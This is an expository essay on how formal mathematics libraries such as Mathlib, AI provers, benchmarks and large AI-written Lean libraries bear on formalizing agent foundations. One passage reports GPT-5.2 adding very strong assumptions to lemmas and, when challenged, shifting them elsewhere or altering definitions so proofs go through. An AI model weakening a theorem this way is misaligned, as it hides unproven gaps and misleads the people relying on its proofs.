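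Review is the other slow step. Lean can check that a proof is correct, but someone with experience has to judge whether the mathematics is set up well. Baanen and colleagues explain that the same mathematics can usually be set up in several ways, some much easier to use than others. Reviewers also teach newcomers, which takes time but produces future reviewers. Most maintainers also have teaching, administrative or supervision duties. Brasca describes a 275-line contribution about number fields that received around ten comments and took two weeks to be accepted.

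Mathlib's open pull requests roughly tripled, from over 500 in September 2022 to about 1,500 in August 2025, while the number of maintainers hardly changed. Only about 160 of those open in 2022 were waiting for a reviewer, and some pull requests wait for their authors or for other changes. But Rothgang said in an October 2025 talk that Mathlib had a "review bottleneck", and Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MathlibPR*, agree that review has recently been limiting the library's growth.

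AI has probably made the queue worse, although the evidence is thin. In the blog post *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman attributes part of the rise in open pull requests to AI coding tools, but admits to having only maintainers' reports of more spam and no statistics. In August 2026, Rothgang complained of contributors who submit AI-written code without understanding it well and then use AI to answer reviewers. He said the code was not good enough for Mathlib and warned that this behavior could burn reviewers out. Contributors must now disclose any use of AI and may not use it to write comments.

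In May 2026 the Lean community's *Maintainers page* included a 151-line contribution that a newcomer had refined with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It had been in review for 43 days and had received 58 comments, some from bots. This is a single case, and newcomers' code tends to need more attention.

AI might eventually do some of the reviewing. Xie and colleagues tested language models on pull requests from Mathlib's history, all of which compiled. The models struggled to distinguish pull requests that were ready to accept from those that their authors later revised or that were never accepted.

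One way to avoid the queue is to build a separate library with lower standards. Morrison and Commelin proposed one for AI-written mathematics that would accept anything Lean could verify, without human review. By August 2026, Rothgang was recommending Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library built on Mathlib, to people who simply want a large open collection of formal mathematics.

Researchers in agent foundations could also keep their library outside Mathlib, and they might have to. Rothgang calls the question of what belongs in Mathlib controversial, and lists maintainers' expertise and review capacity among the practical limits. A separate library would avoid the wait for review, but its owners would have to repair it whenever a change to Mathlib broke something. Moving code into Mathlib later is also slow. The Freiman–Ruzsa project's page in *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture* dates from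 well after the proof and still describes the transfer to Mathlib as current work.

### Can libraries keep up with research?

In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), the number theorist Alex Kontorovich argues that formal libraries built at human speed can't catch up with research mathematics. He wrote that he could not state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, and that the libraries would have to grow by orders of magnitude before he could do research with them. He assumes that research mathematics grows exponentially at a rate δ and formal libraries at a rate ε, so the share of mathematics that the libraries cover is proportional to e^((ε − δ)t), where t is time. If δ is larger than ε, as he believes, that share shrinks towards zero even though the libraries keep growing.

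He gives no figures for either rate, and Mathlib's recent growth makes the inequality doubtful. By the table's counts, the number of theorems in Mathlib rose by about 31% a year between September 2022 and August 2026. Research mathematics would have had to more than double every three years to grow faster than that, which is hard to believe. The comparison is crude, because a small lemma in Mathlib counts the same as the main theorem of a paper.

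Lines of code support Kontorovich better. Commelin (2021), in *mathlib growth*, read the statistics as showing linear growth. The number of contributors was rising but the number of lines added each month was not, and he suggested that an old contributor left for every new one who arrived. Between 2022 and 2025 Mathlib grew by about a million lines, or roughly 330,000 a year, which is a third of its size in 2022 but a sixth of its size in 2025. If the yearly amount stays constant, the percentage growth will keep falling and eventually drop below any fixed rate of growth in research, so Kontorovich could be right about the long run even if he was wrong about these years.

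For agent foundations, though, coverage of the subjects its theorems use matters more than coverage of mathematics as a whole. A small field can catch up if it has few prerequisites and someone formalizes them. That is unlikely to happen without deliberate effort. Degenne observed after the Freiman–Ruzsa project that Mathlib's contents mostly reflect its contributors' interests, and that each area has only a few contributors.

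Kontorovich proposes using AI to raise ε by translating existing mathematics into Lean. In his workflow, one AI component breaks an argument into small steps, another writes them as Lean statements, and a third proves them. A fourth decides what to retry, and a mathematician can step in at any point. In May 2025 he tried AlphaProof on a lemma about the Riemann zeta function that a mathematician would consider immediate. AlphaProof's proof was barely comprehensible even to experts, but he didn't mind because he only needed Lean to accept it and had no plans yet to offer it to Mathlib.

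AI has since become much faster at writing formal mathematics. The 11-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is over six times as long as everything Mathlib had accumulated in eight years. Mathlib has not sped up in the same way. Its theorem count grew at an annual rate of about 29% in the ten months to August 2026, compared with about 32% over the previous three years. People review every change to Mathlib, so their capacity to review limits how fast it can grow.

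## Benchmarks that make the prover build the missing theory

People cannot expand Mathlib fast enough to cover everything researchers might want to formalize, so a prover may have to fill gaps in the library itself. miniF2F and PutnamBench hardly test this ability, because their problems use concepts Mathlib already has. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study published in November, tested nine AI models on 341 theorems that Mathlib does not directly cover. The models had to write most of the supporting theory themselves.

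### How AutoformBench works

The theorems come from 24 advanced sources, mostly MIT course notes, on subjects ranging from probability to algebraic geometry. The team chose theorems whose foundations are partly in Mathlib, so that a model could make progress on a limited budget. Experts with PhD-level training wrote each statement in Lean and any definitions and lemmas needed to state it. Another expert and the team then reviewed their work.

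Each task contains at least one gap, marked by `sorry`, where a proof should be. Most tasks (230) have one gap, and the other 111 have between 2 and 59. A model solves a task only if it fills every gap.

The model receives the Lean files and the relevant part of the source, including the proof in ordinary language. It can edit files, run Lean and search Mathlib with Loogle, but it has no internet access. It is told that building missing theory is part of the task. It can spend up to $200 on each task, and if it gives up before spending $20, the software normally prompts it to keep working. At the end, Comparator and a second kernel check the result.

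| Model | Tasks solved (of 341) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44% |

All nine models solved 129 of the tasks, and no model solved another 59. Only Astra solved a further 66, and it missed only one task that some other model solved. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra solved 80 more tasks than Sol with the same version of Mathlib. This is direct evidence that a better prover can formalize more theorems even if nobody improves the library.

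The models rarely failed for lack of money, since they gave up with some of their budget left in 1,327 of the 1,369 failed runs. Astra was an exception. It used up its budget in 21 of its 60 failures and might have solved more tasks with a higher limit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the cheaper models, attempted all 341 tasks for about $4,000, or $12 each.

### How much theory the models built

Arnal and colleagues counted 126,388 lines of code that Astra's finished proofs depend on, leaving out abandoned attempts. Supporting declarations, meaning the definitions and lemmas that Astra added, made up 94% of these lines, and the proofs of the target statements made up 6%. The median solution had 300 lines, including 20 lemmas and three new definitions. Even in tasks with a single gap, 93% of the code was in supporting declarations.

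The 94% includes every lemma outside the final proof, whether the lemma belongs to a general theory or is only a step in one argument. A good library would contain the general lemmas but few of the steps that only one theorem uses, so the figure doesn't measure the share of the work that a better library would have saved. For example, if a prover made each of the two intermediate claims in the earlier outline of Euclid's theorem a separate lemma, most of the proof would count as supporting code, even though Mathlib has everything the theorem needs.

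Solution length is more informative. The more code Astra needed for a task, the fewer models solved it, with a correlation of −0.84. This fits the team's view that the difficulty lies in building missing theory, although a long solution can also indicate a hard argument.

The models' average success rate fell from 66.4% on tasks with one gap to 32.5% on tasks with several. This fall does not show that the individual gaps were harder, or that connected theory is harder to build than isolated results, because a model has more chances to fail when it must fill more gaps. The tasks in the second group had a median of five gaps. If every gap were as hard as a single-gap task, and success on one had no bearing on the others, a model would solve only 13% of tasks with five gaps, which is well below the group's actual rate of 32.5%.

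Some fields were much harder than others, and the models mostly struggled with the same ones. Astra and Opus 5 both solved all 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics, but only 11 and 7, respectively, of the 27 on elliptic curves. In a typical pair of models, the weaker one solved only two tasks that the stronger one missed. This lack of specialization suggests that general progress in provers will help a small field such as agent foundations even if nobody trains a model for it. In the theory of computation, which deals with what programs can and cannot do, Astra solved seven of eight tasks and every other model solved four, but eight tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

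### Removing the tools and the textbook

Arnal and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 72 of the tasks with parts of the set-up removed. With all the tools, Sol solved 43 or 44 tasks in each of three runs, and Gemini solved 36 to 38. Without Loogle, Sol solved 44 and Gemini 35. But Sol solved only 4 and Gemini 1 when the team removed both ways of running Lean, so these models can build very little theory without its feedback.

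The team removed Loogle but left Mathlib in place in every run, so the result doesn't show that the library is unimportant. The models could still search Mathlib's files directly, and without Loogle, Sol's median number of file reads per run rose from about 7 to 55.

Access to the textbook made surprisingly little difference. Of the 341 tasks, Opus 5 solved 204 with the textbook and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without. The team attributes this to the models' existing knowledge of mathematics. A written proof might help more in agent foundations, where the argument is less likely to appear in many forms in a model's training data.

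AutoformBench leaves out two parts of the work of formalizing a new field. People had already chosen the definitions in the statements, so the models never had to work out how to define the objects in them. Each task also starts from scratch, so a model cannot reuse what it built for the previous one. AutoformBot, an earlier system from Meta, instead formalizes whole textbooks.

### Missing lemmas, definitions and subjects

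Many of the gaps in Mathlib are small. *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers facts that mathematicians use without comment but that the library lacks, such as the fact that two random quantities have the same variance if they are equal with probability 1. GPT-5.1 read 109 Mathlib files and proposed thousands of such lemmas, of which 4,028 remained after several rounds of filtering. The best model proved 19% of them, and seven models together proved 1,506 (37%).

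These scores are low given how simple the facts are, but they are poor evidence about current provers. The models date from 2025, could not search Mathlib and had only two chances to repair a failed proof. Some of the statements were also wrong. Experts tried 138 that no model had proved. They proved 107, and most of the remaining 31 lacked a necessary condition.

The whole process cost about 46 cents per proved lemma, not counting people's time. The team tidied up six lemmas and submitted them to Mathlib, whose maintainers accepted three and rejected one as redundant. So a lemma that is cheap to prove can still take up an expert's time before it enters the library. Liu and colleagues did not run a controlled test of whether these lemmas help a prover with other theorems, leaving that for later work.

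A small gap can also expose a problem with a definition. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) gives an example from stochastic optimization, which looks for the lowest point of a function using noisy measurements of its slope. A textbook assumes that the measurements are right on average at any fixed point. Its proof then uses this assumption, without explanation, at a point that depends on the noise in earlier measurements. Lean requires a separate lemma for this step, and nobody can prove that lemma unless the definition of the algorithm specifies how each new measurement relates to the earlier ones.

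ProofLoom, an AI system, starts from a published algorithm and its proof, and writes the definitions, statement and supporting theory. If it gets stuck on the proof, it can revise the definitions, and a separate AI component rejects revisions that weaken the theorem or add unsupported assumptions. Human reviewers examined how ProofLoom dealt with 43 recorded obstacles. It diagnosed the problem and proposed a faithful repair in 33 cases, and an incorrect repair in one. Without the component that rejects bad revisions, there were six incorrect repairs.

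So AI can do some of the work of fitting definitions to proofs. However, ProofLoom had textbooks and papers that already described the algorithms precisely. It had to find a good way to express those descriptions in Lean, which is easier than deciding what an agent is.

In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) tested translation without asking for proofs. They extracted about 52,000 definitions, theorems and other items from 103 graduate textbooks and recorded which earlier concepts each one uses. The best models translated about 10% of statements correctly, and 16.7% or 20.3% of definitions (the paper gives both figures). On 700 items with especially long chains of prerequisites, the best score was 2.6%.

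The models defined a concept correctly 27.9% of the time when Mathlib already contained it, compared with 16.8% when it did not. We would expect this pattern if a library helps, but it has other explanations. As Patel and colleagues point out, the models have probably seen Mathlib in training, and Mathlib tends to cover the more elementary concepts first.

The low scores also reflect the set-up more than what AI can now do. The models were openly available, far weaker than Astra, and could not run Lean to correct their translations. Being able to run and correct attempts makes a large difference in proving. On AutoformBench's 230 single-gap tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 with a single attempt at each and no tools, compared with 163 in the full set-up. MathAtlas also used a language model for grading, and in a separate test that model agreed with human labels on only 75% of statements and 80%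 of definitions.

The chains of prerequisites averaged about 50 steps in the textbooks on Lie algebras or quantum groups, but only about 6 in those on set theory and logic. Parts of agent foundations that rest mainly on logic may therefore need fewer layers of theory than most of modern mathematics, although even a short chain is a problem if nobody has formalized it.

Benchmark builders sometimes leave a problem out because too much of the theory it needs is missing. Yuan and colleagues describe one that was left out of MathAdv for this reason. It concerns a curved space that is everywhere at least as curved, in a certain sense, as a standard one. If a ball in this space has the same volume as a ball of the same radius in the standard space, then the curvature inside it must be constant. Stating this in Lean requires definitions of several kinds of curvature, volume, balls in curved space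 and the standard spaces themselves. Mathlib lacked many of these, and it also lacked the Bishop–Gromov inequality, which the usual proof depends on.

The team set its 23 problems aside without first asking a prover to build the missing theory. The problems therefore show what people could not conveniently state in Lean, but they don't show what AI is unable to build. *ATLAS* (2025) made a similar choice for an earlier dataset. It reports that translation often failed when Mathlib lacked a definition, so it generated its statements from concepts that Mathlib already had.

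### Experiments that change only the library

AutoformBench compares different provers using the same library. Measuring what a library adds requires giving one prover the same theorems and budget with and without that library. A few experiments have done this for specialized libraries, but there seem to be none for Mathlib or for agent foundations.

*GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) comes closest. It covers language generation in the limit, the study of how a program that sees examples from an unknown language can eventually produce only new, valid ones. Like agent foundations, this is a young field whose papers often use different definitions. Li and Zhang worked with AI to build a library covering 30 of those papers, then tested GPT-5.6 Sol on five new theorems. The model always had the Lean statement, the basic definitions, Mathlib and five related papers. In a third of the runs it had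 nothing else from the new library, and in another third it also had 161 of the library's files.

| Reasoning effort | Proofs found with definitions only | Proofs found with the library |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 19 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| High | 29 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

In total, Sol succeeded in 48 of 100 runs without the library and 79 of 100 with it. The library added 15 or 16 successes at both medium and high effort, while raising the effort from medium to high added only 9 or 10. The library helped about as much at high effort as at medium, whereas it should have helped less if a library and a better prover were substitutes, as in the 100-day example.

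These numbers come from only five theorems, two of which account for 25 of the 31 extra successes. Sol never proved either without the library. With it, Sol proved one in all 20 runs. It proved the other in 5 runs, all at high effort, so that theorem evidently needed both the library and a strong prover.

The experiment also favoured the library in some ways. An AI system generated the candidate theorems from the papers and the library, so they probably suited the library's contents unusually well. Sol had 90 minutes for each run and spent less than $2 on average, far below the $200 limit in AutoformBench. With more time, it might have built the missing lemmas itself. Raising the reasoning effort is a smaller change than switching to a new generation of model.

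Half of these runs also gave Sol a written proof of the theorem, which again made little difference. With definitions only, Sol succeeded in 25 of 50 runs with a written proof and 23 of 50 without one. The theorems were unpublished, so Sol could not have seen the proofs before. This weakens the earlier suggestion that written proofs matter more for unfamiliar results. Here, the library's lemmas helped much more than a written proof.

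Experiments on verifying software and hardware give mixed results on whether a library helps. *VeriBase* (2026) reports that a library built from earlier tasks raised one model's success rate from 69% to 85%. In *CircuitProver* (2026), a library raised the number of solved tasks from 60 of 63 to all 63. The model in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) solved every task with or without the library, but the library saved time and code where it contained useful results and slightly slowed the work where it did not. A library can thus reduce the time and code needed for formalization without changing a benchmark score.

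A larger library is not always better. Simply collecting the code from earlier tasks gave VeriBase 17,145 declarations and a success rate of 65%, lower than with no library. The organized version had 5,940 declarations and a success rate of 85%. *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* (2014) found that extra lemmas helped the automated provers of the time up to a point, but that adding all of them gave the weakest results. These results support Mathlib's practice of reviewing how code is organized as well as whether it is correct.

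*TaoBench* (2026) states problems from Terence Tao's analysis textbook in two equivalent ways, one using definitions that Tao built from scratch and the other using Mathlib's. Provers did about 26% worse with Tao's definitions. Any library for agent foundations would contain many definitions that provers have never seen, so their scores on ordinary Mathlib problems probably overstate how well they would do at first. The tests date from early 2026, so newer models may do better.

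To measure how much a library helps, someone could build one for a part of agent foundations and give a strong prover a set of theorems chosen beforehand, with and without the library. The prover would need a budget closer to AutoformBench's to have a fair chance of building the theory itself. Using a new library avoids most of the problem with removing part of Mathlib, which is that provers have trained on Mathlib and could rewrite many of its lemmas from memory. A test that removed part of Mathlib could therefore understate how much a library helps in a field that has never had one.

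## Large libraries written by AI

A typical AutoformBench solution ran to about 300 lines. Between August and November 2026, AI systems also wrote millions of lines of missing theory, first for one famous theorem and then for an entire reference work on algebraic geometry. These projects show how fast AI can fill a gap in a library when people have already written the mathematics down. They also intensified a debate about whether anyone can use the code afterwards.

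### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London to formalize a more modern proof began in 2024, with £1 million in funding for five years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of Claude agents completed a formal proof in 11 days in August 2026. The proof has about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean.

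Several early attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform divides up a proof. The platform stores each statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can edit a statement after publishing it. An agent may prove a theorem by importing other statements, including unproved ones, and each unproved import becomes a separate problem for someone else. For Euclid's theorem, an agent could publish two claims, that the smallest factor of n! + 1 greater than 1 is prime and that it is at least n, and prove the theorem from them. Two other agents could then work on the claims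 at the same time without downloading the main proof. Once both claims were proved, the platform would mark the theorem as proved.

In an ordinary shared project, by contrast, changing one file forces Lean to recheck every file that depends on it. Agents also interfere with each other's work, and several may formalize the same lemma in incompatible forms. Prove2Me keeps an ordinary-language description of every statement, so an agent can search for an existing result instead of proving it again.

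An agent can still waste time trying to prove a false statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before another agent tried to prove it, and that this caught several false statements early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after reasoning about a particular case, but another agent computed that case and found a counterexample.

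The agents overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish the argument for a theorem of Barry Mazur's. They finished it that evening. A later step, which they had also expected to take weeks, took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

People wrote no mathematics during the run and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally suggested priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents depended heavily on earlier human work. They followed a published exposition of Wiles's proof, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an older formalization. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard points out that the new argument works only for prime exponents of at least 17, and that the older formalization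 covers the smaller ones.

Because Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements it imports, Anthropic then rebuilt everything as a single Lean project. Comparator and a second kernel accepted the result, and Buzzard compiled the code and ran Comparator himself.

The final theorem is unusually easy to trust because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Even if the agents defined some intermediate object too narrowly, the theorem would still mean the same thing. Theorems in agent foundations will rarely have this advantage. A theorem about FairBots depends on the definition of a FairBot, so somebody has to read that definition, however good the prover is.

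### What the Fermat code is like as a library

The agents had to build much that Mathlib lacked, including modular curves, their Jacobians and several other central objects of modern number theory. But that does not make the code a good library. Anthropic published an assessment that Claude wrote about two weeks after the run. It compares the proof with Buzzard's project and describes what would keep the proof out of Mathlib.

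- About 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of ones in other files. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files.
- The named theorems are restricted versions, proved only in the cases this argument needs. The project's own documentation advises against citing them as the general results.
- Anthropic published the files without comments, and many lemmas have machine-generated names.
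- Moving to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib meant changing 26% of the 29,511 proof files, and 19% needed individual repair.
- A clean build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory.

Claude's assessment is an AI's review of its own work, but most of its findings are simple counts that anyone can repeat with the public code. Buzzard's experience agrees with the last one. The proof took him nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib and has about six times as many lines, so each line takes roughly three times as long.

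Buzzard was nevertheless enthusiastic. He told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon", because the proof has many layers and the agents built the higher ones on the lower ones. He was impressed that AI could formalize thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, but wrote in his own post that mathematicians learn essentially nothing from the work about the theorem, which he was already 99.9% sure was correct.

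He continued his project. Anthropic's proof goes much further than the one he had promised his funders, which only had to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s. But he had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, which he was still doing, and to produce a document that helps people explore the modern proof, which he thought Anthropic was unlikely to do.

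### Textbooks and the Stacks Project

Other teams formalize whole books, which makes more sense if the aim is a library. A textbook states its results in general form because its author doesn't know how readers will use them.

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30,000 Claude agents formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, over 500 pages long, in a week. AutoformBot, the same Meta group's successor system, covered 26 open-access textbooks. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting library, also called ATLAS, has over 45,000 declarations and 500,000 lines. One agent reads a book and plans the tasks so that each comes after those it depends on, other agents formalize the statements, and reviewer agents inspect the results before they are added to the shared code.

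AutoformBot did not finish formalizing the books. It succeeded on 2,855 of 4,007 target statements (71%), according to *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, a summary of the paper by the blogger cnfjlhj. This figure may include theorems that are not fully proved, because Rammal and colleagues count a theorem as a success if its own proof is complete, even if a lemma it relies on still contains a `sorry`. Slides from Meta (2026) describe a failure called "infrastructure panic", in which agents give up easily when they discover that supporting theory is missing. AutoformBot ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than every model in AutoformBench.

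The Stacks Project is a reference work on algebraic geometry, about 7,500 pages long, that Johan de Jong started in 2005 and hundreds of mathematicians have improved. On 4 November 2026, Axiom Math announced a formalization of all of it, in some 16 million lines, in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. Coordinated groups of AI agents translated and proved thousands of theorems in parallel. Axiom calls the result the largest integrated, reusable library of formal mathematics ever built.

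The company has a stronger case than Anthropic that its work can be reused. The Fermat proof had a single target, whereas the Stacks Project is meant to be cited, and each Lean declaration links to the permanent tag of a result that geometers already use. But the Stacks Project was also exceptionally well suited to formalization, because its editors require a proof of every theorem, state every assumption, and record which earlier results each step uses. A young field such as agent foundations can't be expected to have a text like that, so AI agents would have to do much of the organizing that de Jong and his collaborators did by hand.

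### Time and money

Only some of the developers have stated what they spent. The table gives the published figures.

| Project | Who did the work | Lines of Lean | Time | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Imperial | people | not given | five years of funding | £1 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic | AI | 13 million | 11 days | not given |
| Stacks Project, Axiom | AI | 16 million | not given | not given |
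| Combinatorics textbook, Meta | AI | 130,000 | 7 days | $100,000 |
| *Bandit Algorithms* textbook, Prove2Me | AI | 151,000 | 13 days | $400 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* textbook, Prove2Me | AI | 17,000 | 7 days | $200 |

For comparison, the Liquid Tensor Experiment took people 19 months and produced about 91,000 lines. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that their work cost no more than the salaries of a team of human experts. For the Fermat proof, Anthropic says only that the model produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write). Buzzard wondered whether the proof had cost more than his £1 million.

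The reported costs of the Prove2Me projects are low partly because they are the prices of consumer subscriptions, which buy far more computing than the same money would at the metered rates businesses pay. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) spent about $1,200 on subscriptions to formalize the main theorems of seven research papers. The same usage would have cost $13,681 at metered rates, over 11 times as much. A similar adjustment would put the cost of formalizing the *Bandit Algorithms* textbook at several thousand dollars, still far below the $100,000 for the combinatorics textbook a few months earlier.

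Chen and colleagues can't say how much of that fall comes from Prove2Me and how much from newer models, since both changed at the same time. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, concludes from the Fermat proof that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. Anthropic's failed attempts give that view some support, although nobody has run a controlled test. The environment probably matters less for agent foundations, because a few agents can handle a textbook-sized project and only a very large project needs dozens.

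Line counts are also a poor measure of how much mathematics a project contains. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues formalized OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in 14,831 lines, while another AI system used roughly 33,000 for the same proof.

### Assuming cited results

Both of those formalizations of the unit distance proof avoid building some of the theory by taking as axioms two older theorems that the proof cites. They prove only what comes after.

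Soltani Moakhar and colleagues designed their system, Theo, so that it can write a published result as an axiom, with a citation, when a paper relies on that result. A separate AI component checks the axiom's wording against the source. The developers compare this with peer review, in which referees check a paper's own arguments but seldom re-prove the results it cites. If someone later formalizes the cited paper, its theorem can replace the axiom.

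The seven papers needed only 11 extra axioms, all of them in five papers. In the other two, Theo proved the cited results from scratch, so a better prover should need to assume such results less often.

People use the shortcut too. Buzzard's project, for example, assumes results from the 1980s for now. The shortcut makes a formalization harder to trust, because a person has to compare each axiom with the literature, and one missing condition can make an axiom false. Google DeepMind warns readers about this on the front page of *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-formalized papers. Lean has checked the proofs, but people still need to verify that the statements match the papers and that the major cited theorems, which DeepMind calls "megatheorems", are stated correctly.

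An assumption can faithfully state a published claim and still lack a valid proof. This happened when Theo formalized a combinatorics paper from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Theo found a counterexample to one of the paper's lemmas, which invalidated the published proof of a key inequality. It could not find another proof, so it assumed the inequality and proved everything else. The main theorem may well be true, but its Lean version depends on that unproven inequality. If Theo had assumed the inequality from the start, as it does with cited results, the formalization would not have revealed the gap.

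Assuming results doesn't help much with missing definitions, because an author can't state an axiom about an object that hasn't been defined in Lean. Theo therefore defines the missing objects first, then tests each definition by trying to prove well-known facts about the object. If the proofs fail, the definition may be wrong. This should work for standard ideas that agent foundations takes from logic or probability. It will work less well for a newly proposed definition of an agent, because there may be no well-known facts to test it against.

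### The case against rough code

Mathematicians were debating libraries of this kind months before the Fermat proof. In February 2026, Buzzard (2026), in *sloplib* ("slop" is slang for low-quality AI output), asked on the Lean community's chat what exactly would go wrong if AI wrote and maintained a rough extension of Mathlib. He expected proofs ten times too long and badly chosen definitions, but also theorems that couldn't yet be stated in Mathlib because it was growing too slowly. He asked because many people thought the idea was bad and he had no coherent argument for why, not because he was proposing to build the library.

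Several people raised concerns about large libraries written by AI. Anne Baanen expected huge files that would need many powerful machines to compile. Joseph Myers suspected that the waste would multiply, since proofs ten times too long would use ten times too many lemmas, each duplicated in slightly different versions. The code for a theory n layers deep could be 10ⁿ times too long. Anatole Dedecker had trouble imagining that AI could prove anything without Mathlib's careful design, and expected it to have difficulty using its own designs. Chris Birkbeck worried that people would stop contributing to Mathlib if a rough version of their work already existed elsewhere.

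Shreyas Srinivas had tried something similar. He spent an evening guiding GPT-5.2 through a famous result in distributed computing, which says that networked computers can't be guaranteed to reach agreement if one of them may fail. The definitions went smoothly. Then the model began adding very strong assumptions to important lemmas, and when he objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. Buzzard asked how Srinivas knew that paying for a better AI wouldn't solve the problem.

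The Fermat proof settles part of this argument. Baanen was right about the machines. Myers was right about duplication, but it did not grow out of control. Only about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere. Dedecker's doubt held up least well, because the agents built a very deep theory largely on their own earlier results, and a better AI turned out to be much of the answer.

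Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that "a formal artifact is not worth much if nobody uses it". The seven signatories, who include Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz, Rémy Degenne and Kim Morrison, are among the most experienced people in the field. They think the Fermat code probably has little lasting value. Mathematicians did not seriously doubt Fermat's Last Theorem, so confirming it adds little. A formalization is valuable when people can use it to find generalizations, connect different fields or improve their concepts, and code that nobody can read does not help with this.

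Their best evidence comes from sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal balls together as densely as possible. Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions, and a team of mathematicians was formalizing her proof when the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written formalization of her higher-dimensional results in February 2026. The original team continued its own formalization of the eight-dimensional result. It also tried to clean up the AI's code, but found it easier to discard the code and start again.

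The seven also think rough libraries can do harm. Spending millions of dollars on code that nobody uses would be a waste, and it could also discourage good research and disrupt the habits it depends on. They consider a bad formalization of known results worse than none, partly because a large failure would make it hard to try again.

They are not opposed to AI. The sphere-packing team used a lot of it in the version it kept, and the seven want a comprehensive formal library on an unprecedented scale. They also accept that checking is valuable in itself when a result is in doubt, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, most of which human readers can't understand.

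That last point makes their objection weaker for agent foundations. Far fewer people have checked its theorems than have checked Fermat's Last Theorem, so researchers could learn something new even from ugly code. But their point about improving concepts applies more strongly. Researchers who are still choosing their definitions will want to change one and see which theorems still hold. In a library full of duplicated and over-specialized lemmas, a small change could break thousands of files. They could ask AI to rebuild the library each time, as the sphere-packing team did once, but they would have to pay for every rebuild.

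### Cleaning up, and signs of reuse

Some projects now try to automate the cleaning. In AINTLIB, a number theory library, Claude agents pick up tickets to tidy a proof, split it up or generalize a result. Meta's listed next steps include turning its textbook code into reusable infrastructure in Mathlib's style.

Tau Ceti, the AI-written library, is meant to avoid the mess from the start. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) reports that the organization that develops Lean incubated it. AI writes and reviews the code, while people write the roadmaps and the rules for review. According to Lean's page on the library, an automated process checks for a new version of Mathlib every hour, and AI agents repair whatever the update breaks. This addresses the Fermat code's maintenance problem, though the page doesn't give the cost.

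There is some evidence that people build on AI-written libraries. Reservoir's *TauCeti*, an entry in Lean's package index, lists nine packages that depend on Tau Ceti, including a library of verified computer algebra and another AI-written library that also covers physics. The number overstates outside interest, since the algebra library appears twice and some of the other packages belong to Lean's own developers. Reservoir's *SphereCeti* shows another package that uses Tau Ceti, from the same account that hosts the human sphere-packing project. If the people who discarded one body of AI-written code are now using another, they objected to the quality of the first rather than to its being written by AI.

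Li and Zhang used AI to write a library for language generation. It gives more direct evidence of usefulness because it helped a prover with new theorems. The library covers a single young field, so it is a closer model for agent foundations than 16 million lines of algebraic geometry. Prove2Me also encourages reuse by giving contributors credit when other proofs import their statements. The platform hosted 186 projects by September, according to DAPLab, but neither DAPLab nor Chen and colleagues report how often one project uses another's results.

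### What a missing library costs now

In 2024, writing a missing library took experts years. AI has reduced that to days or weeks for mathematics that people have already written out in detail. The theory behind Fermat's Last Theorem was perhaps the hardest test available, and Buzzard's five-year plan did not aim to formalize all of it.

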